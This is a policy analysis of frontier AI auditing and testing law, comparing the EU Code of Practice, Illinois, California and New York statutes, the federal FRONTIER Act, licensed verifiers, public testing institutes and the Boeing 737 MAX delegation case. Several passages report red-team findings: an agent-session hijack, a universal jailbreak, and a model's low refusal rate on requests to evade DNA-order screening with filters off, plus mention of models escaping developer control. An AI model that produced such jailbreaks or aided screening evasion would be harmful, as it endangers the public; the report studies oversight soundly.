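### Europe's code and its exceptions

The AI Act treats a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if it is among the most capable available, and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's law and the federal bill use a threshold ten times as high. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour. The developer must reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act itself does not require an outsider to take part in any of this.

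The Code of Practice requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer may skip the independent evaluation if the model is no more dangerous in that respect than one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not appoint anyone qualified. In the latter case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

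Each exception has a good reason. Evaluators are scarce, and repeating a full assessment for every minor update would waste their time. But the developer largely judges for itself whether a new model is as safe as an old one. The exception for developers that fail to find an evaluator could also reward a company for offering poor terms, since an evaluator may turn down a contract that allows only four days of testing and forbids publication. The Code partly guards against this by making the developer explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluators.

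By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the promise about outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign. A company that has not signed the Code must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so, but it can try to show compliance with internal tests alone.

The duties for new models began in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine anyone for breaking them. The Commission said that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can't fine a company quickly, because it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Developers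 of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's right to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf may be the most useful of the new powers for outside checking. The Commission still has to find and pay these experts, but the developer cannot choose them and risks a fine if it refuses them access. They would therefore have the protection that METR and SecureBio lack when they negotiate with a company.

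### Three states, one audit

California tried to require audits before Illinois did. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed the following year, instead requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

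Under California's SB 53, a company's framework must describe how it uses outside assessors, and its report on each new model must disclose how far they were involved. A company that used none can comply by saying so. Companies must also report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53, shortens the normal deadline to 72 hours. Two other Californian bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern who may act as an auditor.

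The Illinois law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Much of the rest of SB 315 follows the Californian and New York laws. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

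Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. After an accident, investigators could use the report to find out what the auditor had already told the company.

Illinois delayed both its audit and framework requirements until January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that developers can use the time to combine their compliance work for the three states. By then most developers will have had a framework under California's law for two years, so the first auditors should at least have a record to examine.

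### Two checks in the federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill puts developers into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Large developers must also register, publish and follow a framework, and hire an auditor every year. Very large developers must also undergo ongoing assessment by an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses.

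The annual auditor would determine whether the company had substantially complied with its own framework. The audit report must describe any important departures and the reasons for them, and assess whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough authority. It must also list the auditors and any conflicts of interest they have.

An auditor would have a legal right of access to the records, systems and staff reasonably necessary for the job. Evaluators currently have to negotiate for this access. The company could still forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes, and could require the auditor to work on its premises. These limits protect trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding a year later.

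The developer would also choose and pay its auditor. The bill bars either from having a financial interest in the other and bans any payment that depends on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest". If the phrase covers only shareholdings and similar stakes, a consultancy could audit a developer that also pays it large fees for other work, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron.

The bill is also unclear about which version of an audit report the Commerce Department would receive. One clause gives the department access to a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send it an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes with redactions. Brundage's institute, AVERI, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but asked Congress to clarify some of the auditing provisions.

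The verification organisation has a harder task, since it must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The bill calls them acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. This test at least comes from outside the company, but the verifier would have to estimate both the model's benefits and the chance of a disaster, and neither estimate is likely to be precise. A very useful model could also pass with a level of risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

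The federal tiers depend on spending as well as revenue, unlike those in the state laws. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A developer that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an Illinois audit but not a federal one. A developer that spends billions but sells almost nothing would need neither, although its models might be just as dangerous.

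### Should federal law replace the state laws?

As introduced, the federal FRONTIER Act would override some state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect minors, regulate the people and companies that use AI, and set conditions for their own purchases.

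The sponsors evidently intended the clause to cover laws already in force, although the word "new" could suggest otherwise. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of its targets. If Congress passed the bill in that form, the Illinois audit requirement could disappear before anyone had carried out an audit.

The bill also sets no delay for pre-empting state laws, but gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire an auditor. For most of that year, neither the states nor the federal government could hold them to a framework. AVERI wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, which would be an easy change.

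Supporters of pre-emption say that companies need one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group estimates pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

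The argument is more convincing for AI law as a whole than for frontier safety. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws largely harmonised and says they already amount to a national standard in practice. A developer can meet all the reporting deadlines by keeping to the shortest. The main extra cost is the audit that Illinois requires, and the federal bill would require one too.

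Opponents worry most that states will lose the ability to go further. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance. The July bill narrowed pre-emption to the three areas but dropped the time limit.

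A permanent federal ceiling on state rules is a bigger risk for frontier AI than for most industries because developers and legislators keep discovering gaps in the rules. Congress might not return to the subject for years. A state can act sooner, as Illinois did when it added an audit requirement to California's framework less than a year after California adopted it.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrain the states without a statute. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and that the bill died. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil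 liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. The Utah case shows that political pressure can sometimes stop a bill without that authority.

### After the midterm elections

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make federal protections a minimum for states instead of a maximum. It would override only weaker state laws. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

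Someone would have to decide which state laws are more protective, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. The Illinois law is hard to judge because it would cover some developers below the federal spending threshold but has nothing like the federal assessment of whether safeguards are adequate. A court could reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or one duty at a time. The final text should specify how to compare them, or companies will spend the first years litigating the question.

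The November elections improved the prospects for a federal floor. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Ted Lieu of California, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling and is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed having the National Security Agency review powerful models before release.

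The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. President Trump could veto a new version, and industry has less reason to support a bill that leaves stricter state laws in place.

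### When the company's promise becomes the legal test

Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own safety framework mainly risked embarrassment. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can now seek a penalty if a large developer fails to follow its published framework, although the developer still writes most of the rules it must follow. In Illinois, an outside auditor will look for violations that the state would otherwise be unlikely to discover.

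Suppose such an audit had covered OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. An auditor could have read the internal test results and asked staff when they first believed the model had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt development until safeguards are ready. If the evidence supported OpenAI's date of 1 September, the auditor would have had to report compliance, even if the auditor thought it unwise to let a company choose when its strictest rule applies.

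Making commitments legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lawyer who reviews a draft framework will prefer "we may pause development" to "we will pause development", because only the second can lead to a penalty. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. An auditor who examined only the compliance framework might have had nothing to report when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

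This separation lets companies experiment with ambitious policies without being sued for every missed deadline, and it may make the legal document clearer. But the audit then covers the weaker set of promises. A company can also revise the legal document, though SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year, so a company could no longer pass its audit by promising almost nothing. But the department would need the expertise to write those requirements and would have only 180 days to issue the first version.

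### Audits before audit standards

A legal duty to hire an auditor creates immediate demand for audits, but training auditors and agreeing on how they should work takes longer. The FRONTIER Act would require audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing approaches". In accounting, that phrase refers to a large body of written standards. Frontier AI had no such body of standards at the start of 2026, so two auditors could follow different methods and both claim to meet the requirement.

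The laws deal with the shortage of qualified people in different ways. Europe's Code excuses a developer that has looked for qualified people and found none. Illinois allows about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of the duty. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would not need a verification organisation until a year after the government had licensed one that could take on a client. A single licence would start that year for all of them, so several of the world's largest companies could compete for the same verifier.

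Illinois has the best of these solutions because its deadline gives evaluators a reason to expand without giving anyone an excuse to skip the audit. The law could still produce poor audits in its first year or two. Large accounting and consulting firms can hire quickly, while the non-profits that know the models best have small teams. If the first developers to buy audits mostly want a signature, the firms with the most staff may establish how audits are done before the specialists agree on a standard such as an expanded AEF-1.

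Legislators set a date for audits before the criteria were ready, which may help produce those criteria. Auditors learn what a good audit needs partly by doing audits, and few people will pay to develop a standard that nobody has to use. A fixed date pushes developers and evaluators to settle their differences, as long as the state is ready to revise its rules after seeing the first reports.

### Does a mandate produce only the minimum?

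Critics of mandatory audits expect companies to do only what the law demands. Once a statute defines an adequate audit, companies have a reason to hire the cheapest firm that can provide one, and a manager who wants a more demanding evaluator has to justify the extra cost. Staff may also spend their time preparing documents for the auditor instead of testing the model. The false readings in Gujarat came from audits the state required, and they show how badly mandatory audits can go wrong.

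The voluntary system already allows companies to do less than the minimum a mandate would set. Meta could refuse to sign the Code, OpenAI could offer its evaluators narrower access than its chief executive had promised, and no court can enforce the White House Accord. A mandate matters most for companies that would otherwise do nothing, and companies that want to do more than it requires can still do so.

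Laws can also require what evaluators have struggled to negotiate. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors the right to see records and interview staff, and would require the company to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer couldn't quietly withdraw, as participants in METR's pilot could. With these rights, even an unimaginative auditor might find more than an excellent one who depends on the company's goodwill.

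The critics are probably right that if an audit only compares a company's conduct with its own framework, developers will learn to write frameworks that are easy to satisfy and the audits will become routine. Their fear that a mandate will drive out better voluntary checks has less support so far. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access three months after Illinois enacted its law, and that access is wider than anything the state will require. This is weak evidence against the fear, because the Illinois audits have not begun and nobody yet knows whether companies will keep paying for both kinds of check.

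## Should governments license private auditors or do the testing themselves?

A government that wants frontier AI checked can license private organisations or employ its own testers. California chose private auditors in laws its governor signed in September 2026, but developers don't have to hire one. Britain and the United States run public testing institutes, which can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Experience in other industries suggests that governments should divide the work, with public employees testing for the most serious dangers and closely supervised private firms doing the rest.

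### A market for regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators but may choose which. The private regulator writes the detailed rules, picks the tests and monitors its clients. The government monitors the results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator that performs badly.

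A government might decide, for example, that no model on sale may enable an amateur to break into a hospital's network. One private regulator might test each model before release, and another might monitor how customers use it. If monitoring worked as well at half the price, developers would switch to the second regulator, and the first would have to improve.

Supporters of licensing say private regulators have expertise and speed that governments lack. A private regulator can pay the salaries specialists expect and rewrite a test within days. It can also work for clients in several countries.

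The policy writer Dean Ball calls his version "private governance". According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Ball compares it to bank supervision, and Fathom, the non-profit that Freedman heads, turned it into model legislation. Fathom's version relies on private bodies called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a mark of trust and more legal certainty, whereas Hadfield and Clark's plan would require them to take part.

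A voluntary scheme is easier to pass into law, but a developer that dislikes every verifier can stay out of it. Fathom now accepts that participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but would keep it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

Connecticut has gone furthest with the voluntary kind. A law it passed in spring 2026 lets the state's consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

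### Who disciplines the verifiers?

AI Frontiers objects that under these schemes a developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it. Competition would then reward verifiers for being quick and skilful, but also for leniency. Credit rating agencies and Gujarat's pollution auditors competed for clients in the same way, with poor results.

Defenders reply that IVOs would differ from the rating agencies, which nobody licensed to meet a safety target, because a government could shut down an IVO that was too lenient with its clients. Fathom adds that IVOs should examine the models with their own tools, not merely confirm that a company follows its own policy.

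Both replies work only if the government can recognise a bad verifier. But advocates of licensing start from the claim that governments lack the expertise to write good rules. Officials who can't design a test of a model's hacking skills may also struggle to tell a good test from a poor one.

Hadfield and Clark's plan partly addresses this, because judging results can be easier than writing rules. A health department can count a hospital's infections without knowing how to perform surgery. The same approach could work for common harms from AI, such as fraud or bad medical advice.

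Judging private auditors by their clients' safety records fails for rare disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict auditor's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a lenient auditor's clients have a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict auditor has about a 98 per cent chance of a clean record (0.995 to the power of 5), and the lenient one has about a 90 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 5). The government would probably see two clean records. To tell the auditors apart, it would have to judge their methods, which takes much of the expertise that private auditors were supposed to supply.

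Fathom has done more than any other group to promote the model, but it concedes part of this point. It says a competitive market suits the voluntary scheme better than the compulsory one, and leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. The concession is significant because catastrophic risk is the main reason for treating frontier AI separately.

AI Frontiers proposes replacing the licensed verifier with compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that approved a careless developer would have to pay the resulting claims. For harms that insurers can price, this is a better incentive than a fee. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer owns, and an insurer that can lose only a fixed sum has no financial reason to worry about damage beyond it. Some insurers have also wanted to exclude AI risks altogether.

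The industry's proposals differ on how much to leave to private firms. Fathom compares the federal discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act with proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI published around the same time. The federal draft and Anthropic's framework would have CAISI, the American government's testing centre, decide how safe a model must be. OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI decide only how auditors should measure safety, and developers would hire the auditors themselves. If the government sets only the method, auditors could measure safety precisely but have no agreed limit to compare the results with.

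### What California enacted

California's SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), and AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a registry of AI auditors. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026.

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, shows that the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for IVOs by January 2028. An applicant must submit its qualifications and its proposed tests and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency must also set procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for poor work, false statements or weak cybersecurity.

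An IVO may accept payment at normal market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rule forbids a bonus for a favourable report, but it doesn't remove the fear of losing the client next year, which is the conflict of interest that AI Frontiers warns about.

California has set up licensing for IVOs but does not require companies to hire one. Hadfield and Clark thought a regulatory market needed that requirement.

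Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 offered developers more in return for joining. The original 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption that could have protected developers sued over models these bodies had certified.

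| Version of SB 813 | Who would set the criteria | What a company would gain in court |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | Private bodies that the Attorney General designated | A presumption in its favour if it held a certificate |
| June 2026 draft | A new state commission of seven members | No shield, though failing a standard would not by itself make the company liable |
| Law of September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency, with advice from working groups | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case; failing a standard does not by itself make the company liable |

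Dropping the presumption was sensible, because it could have made it much harder for people harmed by a model to win their case just because the defendant had bought a certificate. But legal protection was the main reason to join a voluntary scheme, and a company that joins now gets only a better reputation and a little help in court.

Lawyers aren't sure how much an audit would help a company that is sued. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the framework's wording as unclear but suggests that judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the company if the victim's lawyers obtained the report and found a warning that managers had ignored.

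The final law also omits the commission, which would have written two sets of standards, a minimum for complying with state law and an advanced one based on emerging best practice. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June draft, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that the commission's seven members could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Under the final law, the agency consults working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so engineers who know the subject will also help decide who may check their employers.

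AB 1405 is stricter about who may work as an auditor. From January 2029, only people and firms on the state's registry may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). In 2025 the agency estimated that the draft would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

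Registered auditors may not seek a job with a client while they are auditing it. This rule is clearer than the evaluators' own checklist, which did not ask about job talks. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version does not. According to Mondaq, auditors also may not review their own earlier work, must keep their reports for at least ten years, and must describe the limits of each audit.

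The definition of a covered audit probably excludes tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because those tests don't examine compliance with state law. Unregistered groups could then still sell them, and California would regulate the people who check a developer's procedures more closely than those who test its models.

### California's expert group wants more

Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the agency to carry them out faster. It must now publish the IVO criteria by May 2027, and the registry should also open that year. In the same order, he convened four experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws.

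The group's advice went into a report that the state published in November. The members were Hadfield, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, Stanford professor Rob Reich and former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman. They want the state to set minimum standards for all AI companies and to require independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

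Private verifiers would still do most of this work, but with less freedom than in a market. Licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the experts also want California to consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting developers choose their evaluators. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

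If officials assigned the verifiers, verifiers would compete little for developers' business and would have to impress the state instead. This possibility is more interesting because Hadfield, who contributed to the report, helped to invent the model in which developers choose their verifiers. Her involvement also means that the report's support for licensed verifiers isn't an independent endorsement of her idea.

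The report proposes funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The surcharge would widen the price gap between thorough and cheap audits, which would discourage companies from buying more checks. A levy on revenue or computing power would raise the same money without this effect.

None of this is law yet. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue an order the following week to help agencies prepare for bills based on the report, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Four legislators have drafted such bills, and McNerney has proposed mandatory safety evaluations. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to decide whether to hold a special session, which would allow the laws to take effect at once. He has promised to put independent verification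 into law.

### Public testers without powers

Britain set up UK AISI inside its science and technology ministry in 2023. The institute employs more than 100 technical staff, unusually many for a public body in this field. It has no legal power to enter a laboratory or demand a model, so it negotiates access with each developer.

CAISI belongs to NIST, which is part of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to study their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has had a much smaller staff than its British counterpart, and its access to models has also depended on developers' agreement.

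Public testers can be useful to a willing company. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found a universal jailbreak, one that works for a whole range of dangerous requests, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards before the release. The article concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though it accepts that the fix may have worked.

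Public ownership solves the payment problem, since neither institute needs a developer's fees, but it doesn't solve the access problem. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for access has the same reason as METR to avoid a quarrel with them. Developers can also ignore a public tester's warning as freely as a private evaluator's.

Public bodies are also exposed to politics. A change of minister can redirect a whole institute, which is a bigger disruption than a private evaluator faces when it loses a client. Transformer cites a report that the Commerce Department was about to make Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, head of CAISI, but changed its mind while he was completing the paperwork.

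### A mandatory federal review

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 kept government testing voluntary. MeriTalk reports that the order told agencies to design a scheme in which a developer could let the government examine certain new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The scheme gives agencies no authority to require a licence or approval for a new model.

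The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review compulsory. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again after any substantial modification. It would also have to hand over information on training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

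The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also means that models could be released before the agency finished its work if it were short of staff. Several developers releasing models in the same month could overwhelm a small team.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. He is right about clearances. An official who knows from classified sources how a hostile state attacks power stations can test a model for that method, but a private tester like METR can't. The NSA also employs many of the country's best hackers.

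The NSA has a conflict of interest, however. It gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws, so a model that finds them may be valuable to it. Transformer reported in April that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. The review also leaves out the danger that a model might escape its developer's control, which outside evaluators study closely. A civilian body such as CAISI would have fewer conflicts of interest, though it would need far more staff.

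### What nine audit regimes suggest

In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to decide who should test. They compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, medical software, radio devices and company accounts. For each, they rated the risks, the difficulty of checking and the sensitivity of the information, then looked at how much of the auditing a public body did.

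Public bodies tended to do more of the checking themselves where the risks were severe and uncertain, checks were expensive and the evidence was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the industry. Nuclear cybersecurity fits this description. With radio devices, the potential harm is relatively low and there are too many products for officials to examine each one, so private firms do most of the checking.

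The researchers derived a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks how critical an audit is. If the risks are well understood and the tests are standard, the company may choose its own auditor; otherwise the auditor should be a public body or one that a public body appoints. The government then considers who has, or could efficiently build, the staff and access needed for the expected number of audits. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

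Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in model tests that concern critical risks, require access to a model's inner workings or involve sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could check company governance and most security systems, and run standard benchmark tests through a programming interface. Because there are few frontier developers, the number of difficult tests is manageable for a public body.

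A public body would need hundreds of auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Investigating a single threat could take up to a dozen people. Many of the staff would have to be specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, technical experts make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams. Governments can recruit such people, as the UK has for UK AISI, but neither UK AISI nor its US counterpart, CAISI, was built to inspect every developer continuously.

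The researchers acknowledge that their evidence has clear limits. They recorded how nine regimes divide the work, but did not measure which prevent harm. Their recommendation assumes that arrangements work best when the auditor suits the risk. Their staffing figures are rough, and they scaled them to an American AI industry worth $25 billion, which has grown a great deal since. The study is good evidence that other dangerous industries rarely leave critical checks to auditors whom companies choose, but it can't show that frontier AI would be safer if governments took the same approach.

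### When Boeing's staff worked for the regulator

AI companies like to cite aviation as an example. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Amodei wrote that AI regulation should follow agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Stein and colleagues place aviation among the regimes with heavy public involvement. But the FAA delegates much of the certification work to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

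The FAA delegates work to manufacturers for the same reasons that people give for licensing AI auditors. Manufacturers have the expertise, and the FAA would need a much larger workforce to replace them. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at the manufacturers to act for it, and they reported to FAA staff. Under a system it introduced in 2005, it could authorise a whole company, which then selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw their work.

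The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down. During development, Boeing made it much more powerful and extended it to low-speed flight. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not, and the agency had left much of the detailed safety assessment to Boeing. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights. The crews could not regain control, and the crashes killed 346 people.

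Delegation was only part of the cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS, which affected what airlines had to teach their crews. A regulator that did all its own checks could still have been misled. But the employees doing the delegated checks were a weak safeguard, since they worked for managers who wanted the plane finished on time and cheaply. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported experiencing undue pressure.

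Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it at a large manufacturer and assign them an adviser from its staff. Managers who interfere with these employees risk a fine. Companies must tell the FAA about systems that can alter a plane's path without the pilot's command. The agency must also examine a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates checks of a new safety-critical feature.

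The FAA took over the final sign-off of each new 737 MAX from Boeing in 2019 and began to return some of that work only in 2025. An expert panel ordered by Congress reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against employees who act on the FAA's behalf less likely, but still possible.

An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's delegated engineers, because the developer could not demote its staff or set their pay. It would still depend on the developer for business unless someone else assigned the work. The aviation case therefore exaggerates the independence problem for most licensing proposals, but it is a fair test of what the government would know. The FAA had decades of experience and its own engineers and test pilots, and it still lost track of the feature that mattered most. A state agency that had only licensed AI auditors would be less able to notice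 that a developer had given a model a dangerous new ability between two audits.

The 2020 reforms suggest that a government can let private auditors repeat familiar tests, but that its own experts should examine any new capability that could cause a disaster before the government delegates the checking. Developers should also have to report major changes directly to the government, so that it doesn't have to rely on auditors to ask about them.

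## What does the public get to see?

The public sees mainly what developers publish about their own models. The main document is the system card, which a developer issues with a new model to describe its abilities, its risks and the tests behind those claims. Outside testers publish less, often after the model is on sale. Readers can check very little of what developers or testers publish.

### Where information drops out

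SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, shows how a finding reaches the public. Companies that make custom DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and SecureBio tests whether a model will help someone get past that screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that when OpenAI switched off the model's usual separate filters, the model refused only 2.1 per cent of the test requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October, four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. With the filters on, every version had refused all the requests.

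SecureBio published these figures on 2 December, 15 days after the release. OpenAI published its system card on release day. In the overview, which Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted the refusals after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak. This may or may not be the same problem. A customer who read only the overview could not tell how large the problem was or who had found it.

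Even readers of SecureBio's report can't repeat the test, because OpenAI does not sell the unfiltered versions. That restriction is sensible, since those versions would be the most useful to a criminal. There is weaker justification for other information being lost before it reaches the public.

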